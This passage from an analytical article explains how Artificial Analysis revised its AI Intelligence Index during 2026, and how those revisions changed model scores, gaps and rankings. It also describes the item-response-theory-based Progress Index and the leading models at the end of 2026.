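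### Revisions from August to November

Artificial Analysis revised the index repeatedly over the following months, and the table lists the main changes. The fourth column gives the share of the index's weight that comes from private tests, whose questions or answers developers can't look up.

| Version | Launched | Main changes | Private share | First at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 16 June | IFBench removed, three tests replaced | about 20% | Claude Fable 5, 60 |
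| 4.1.1 | 6 August | New grader models | about 20% | Claude Opus 5, 63 |
| 4.2 | 4 September | GPQA Diamond removed, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf added | 40% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 4.3 | September | 𝜏³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2.1 replaced | 45% | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 |
| 5.0 | 27 October | GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR removed, three tests revised, two added | 60% | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
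| 5.0.1 | November | CritPt v2 regraded | 60% | – |

Readers can check the private share against the published weights. In version 4.3, for example, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience counted for 15% each, CritPt for 10% and AutomationBench-AA for 5%, a total of 45%. The same sum for version 4.1 gives 18%, so the company was evidently rounding when it said that version 4.2 had doubled the figure to 40%.

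Artificial Analysis (2026) said it changed the index in September to make it harder to game and to bring its tasks closer to real work. It had held back updates to keep the index stable during a run of major launches, but decided the leading models were improving too fast to wait for version 5. It dropped GPQA Diamond because leading models had saturated it.

The August update replaced the Google model that graded AA-Omniscience with one from OpenAI, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro's index score rose. Tabbit's *Artificial Analysis's Comprehensive 182-Model Benchmark and End-to-End Latency Evaluation* (2026), a third-party record, lists it at 48 on version 4.1.1, two points higher than in June. The update also corrected grading errors in 𝜏³-Banking, and that correction may have caused the rise.

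The September revisions hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro much more. On 26 October, the day before version 5.0 of the index came out, Artificial Analysis's page on the model still listed its score as 30, slightly above the median of 28 for models in its price class.

Half of version 4.3's weight came from tests that were also in the February index: SciCode, AA-LCR, AA-Omniscience, Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt. If Gemini's results on those tests were still close to February's, they contributed about 24 of its 30 points, and the newer half of the index contributed only about six of a possible 50.

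Some of the newer tests have scoring rules that keep every model's result low. GDP.pdf has 100 questions about long professional documents and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per question. A model gets credit for an answer only if it meets every criterion for that question. If a model had a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would pass only about a quarter of the questions (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). The best result in September was 33%. AutomationBench-AA, which simulates work across business apps such as Gmail and Salesforce, gives partial credit, but none if the model breaks a rule. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on it but completed only 41.6% of the workflows in full without breaking a rule.

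AA-Briefcase is the company's own test of office work. Its 91 tasks come from projects that last several weeks, with thousands of source files such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. Each model gets a rating on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium effort is fixed at 1000. The index converts a rating of 1000 to 25%, so a model with that rating earns less than four of the 15 points available.

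As of version 5.0, none of February's ten benchmarks remains in the index in its original form. AA-Omniscience, CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam remain as revised editions, and the current Terminal-Bench is two editions later than the one used in February. Such revisions can lower a model's score even when its ability is the same. According to Artificial Analysis, the index now uses 40 of CritPt's 70 physics problems, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. If it also solves the 30 removed problems every time, it would score 84% on the full set.

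### Why the gaps don't carry over either

Comparing the gaps between models across index versions works better than comparing their scores, but the size of a point also changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings were 20 points apart on version 4.3 and are 29 points apart on version 5.0. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the same gap doubled from 10 points to 20. Each gap is between two scores for a single model, so the change comes from the index.

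The order can also change. The next table shows models that appeared on more than one version of the index. The 53 for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 comes from an August post by Willison, and most of the version 5.0 scores come from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* at the end of October.

| Model | v4.1 | v4.1.1 | v4.3 | v5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 | 48 | 30 | – |
| MiniMax M3 | 44 | – | – | 19 |
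| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | – | 50 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 63 | 51 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | – | 53 | 36 | 23 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 53 | 50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | – | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 53 | 57 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 53 | 49 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on version 4.3. On version 5.0, Astra scored four points higher and Fable 5.1 four points lower, leaving them eight points apart. Gemini 4 Argon went from one point ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol to five points behind. Fable 5.1 had not become a worse model by October, but a company that chose it in September because it was joint first may have had good reason to check which of the new tests resembled its own work.

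Gemini 3.1 Pro has no score on version 5.0 or 5.0.1. The leaderboard shows a dash for it, as it does for most of the more than 250 models on the site. Only 83 had a score at the end of October. Gemini would probably have scored about 20 or less. MiniMax M3, which was two points behind Gemini in June, scored 19 on version 5.0. Qwen 3.8 27B, which scored 52 in August when Gemini was at 48, scored 20. The estimate is rough because these models may have different strengths from Gemini's, but it rules out a score near February's 57.

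### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched a second measure, the Progress Index, with version 5.0 to deal with this problem. It tracks models on a single scale that is meant to stay the same when the benchmarks change. Artificial Analysis says it estimates this scale with item response theory, so that models released years apart can be compared.

Exam boards use item response theory to compare students who sat different papers. The method gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is:

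P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *θ* is the ability, *b* is the difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. For AI models, a benchmark can replace the question, and the share of tasks a model solves can replace the chance of a correct answer.

Suppose that *a* is 1, and that an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a new one a difficulty of 3. A model with an ability of 2 should score 88% on the old benchmark and 27% on the new one. A later model that takes only the new benchmark and scores 62% would have an ability of about 3.5. With an average of percentages, the best score would appear to drop from 88% to 62%, even though estimated ability rose by 1.5.

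The benchmarks' difficulties aren't known in advance, so the method has to estimate them together with the models' abilities. This requires some models tested on both benchmarks. Without them, a low score on the new benchmark could mean either that the test is harder or that the model is weaker. The six models that appear on both version 4.0 and version 4.1 in the June table provide this kind of link. Artificial Analysis also still runs IFBench on new models, although the benchmark no longer counts toward the index, and those results can connect new models to old ones.

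*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the same idea to AI models and fits their capabilities and benchmark difficulties on one scale. Epoch AI uses this approach for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The paper assumes that accuracy rises roughly in proportion to capability over much of a benchmark's range. Near 0% or 100%, accuracy barely changes with capability, so we can infer little from Gemini's 95.6% on 𝜏²-Bench Telecom about how much harder a test it could have handled.

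The units on such a scale are arbitrary, and Epoch AI warns that scores on its index are meaningful only as differences between models. When it launched the index, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

A common scale can correct for differences in difficulty between tests, but it is less able to correct for differences in what they measure. The formula gives each model one ability score, so it predicts that the stronger of two models will do better on every benchmark. In February, Gemini beat Opus 4.6 by 24 percentage points on IFBench and lost to it by a wide margin on GDPval-AA. No pair of ability scores can fit both results, so the estimate depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the index includes. Epoch AI's index gave both models 156, which hides this disagreement between benchmarks.

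Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* page now charts change over time with the Progress Index and ranks each laboratory's current best model with the Intelligence Index. The Progress Index is the better guide to how far the field has moved since February. For choosing between current models, the Intelligence Index is useful, but results on the individual benchmarks that resemble the intended work are better.

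### The ranking at the end of 2026

Google regained first place one day after version 5.0 of the index came out. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a score of 59, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Google was offering Carbon only to selected users at the time, so most buyers could not yet use it. Claude Fable 5 was also unavailable when it led version 4.1 in June.

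Carbon's results followed much the same pattern as Gemini 3.1 Pro's in February. It came first on four of the nine benchmarks, including AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond and the new test of scientific work on a command line. In office work, its AA-Briefcase rating of 1609 was 126 points higher than Argon's but lower than that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 13 points less on the overall index. The bigger change was in programming. Carbon ranked second on Artificial Analysis's separate index of coding agents, an area where Google's models had usually done poorly.

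Carbon was first for three weeks at most. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 61 and ranked third, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put Neon one point ahead of Carbon, which implies that Carbon's score had risen from 59 to 60, a change as large as its lead over Opus 5.5. The likely reason is version 5.0.1 of the index, for which Artificial Analysis regraded every model on CritPt v2.

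Neon is Google's best model on the index. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is certainly large, but the exact size can't be calculated from the published scores. Argon led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 23 points on version 4.3, and Neon's 61 is 11 points above Argon's 50 on version 5.0. These gaps can't be added to get 34, because a point on one version isn't the same size as a point on the other. The order of the three models is much more reliable, because both gaps are far larger than the likely error.

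Gemini 3.1 Pro was still available in late November at its original price. Artificial Analysis listed one company offering it through an API, down from three in October. The index no longer ranks the model, but according to its current methodology, it still uses Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as one of three judges that check whether other models' work on AA-Briefcase meets the requirements.
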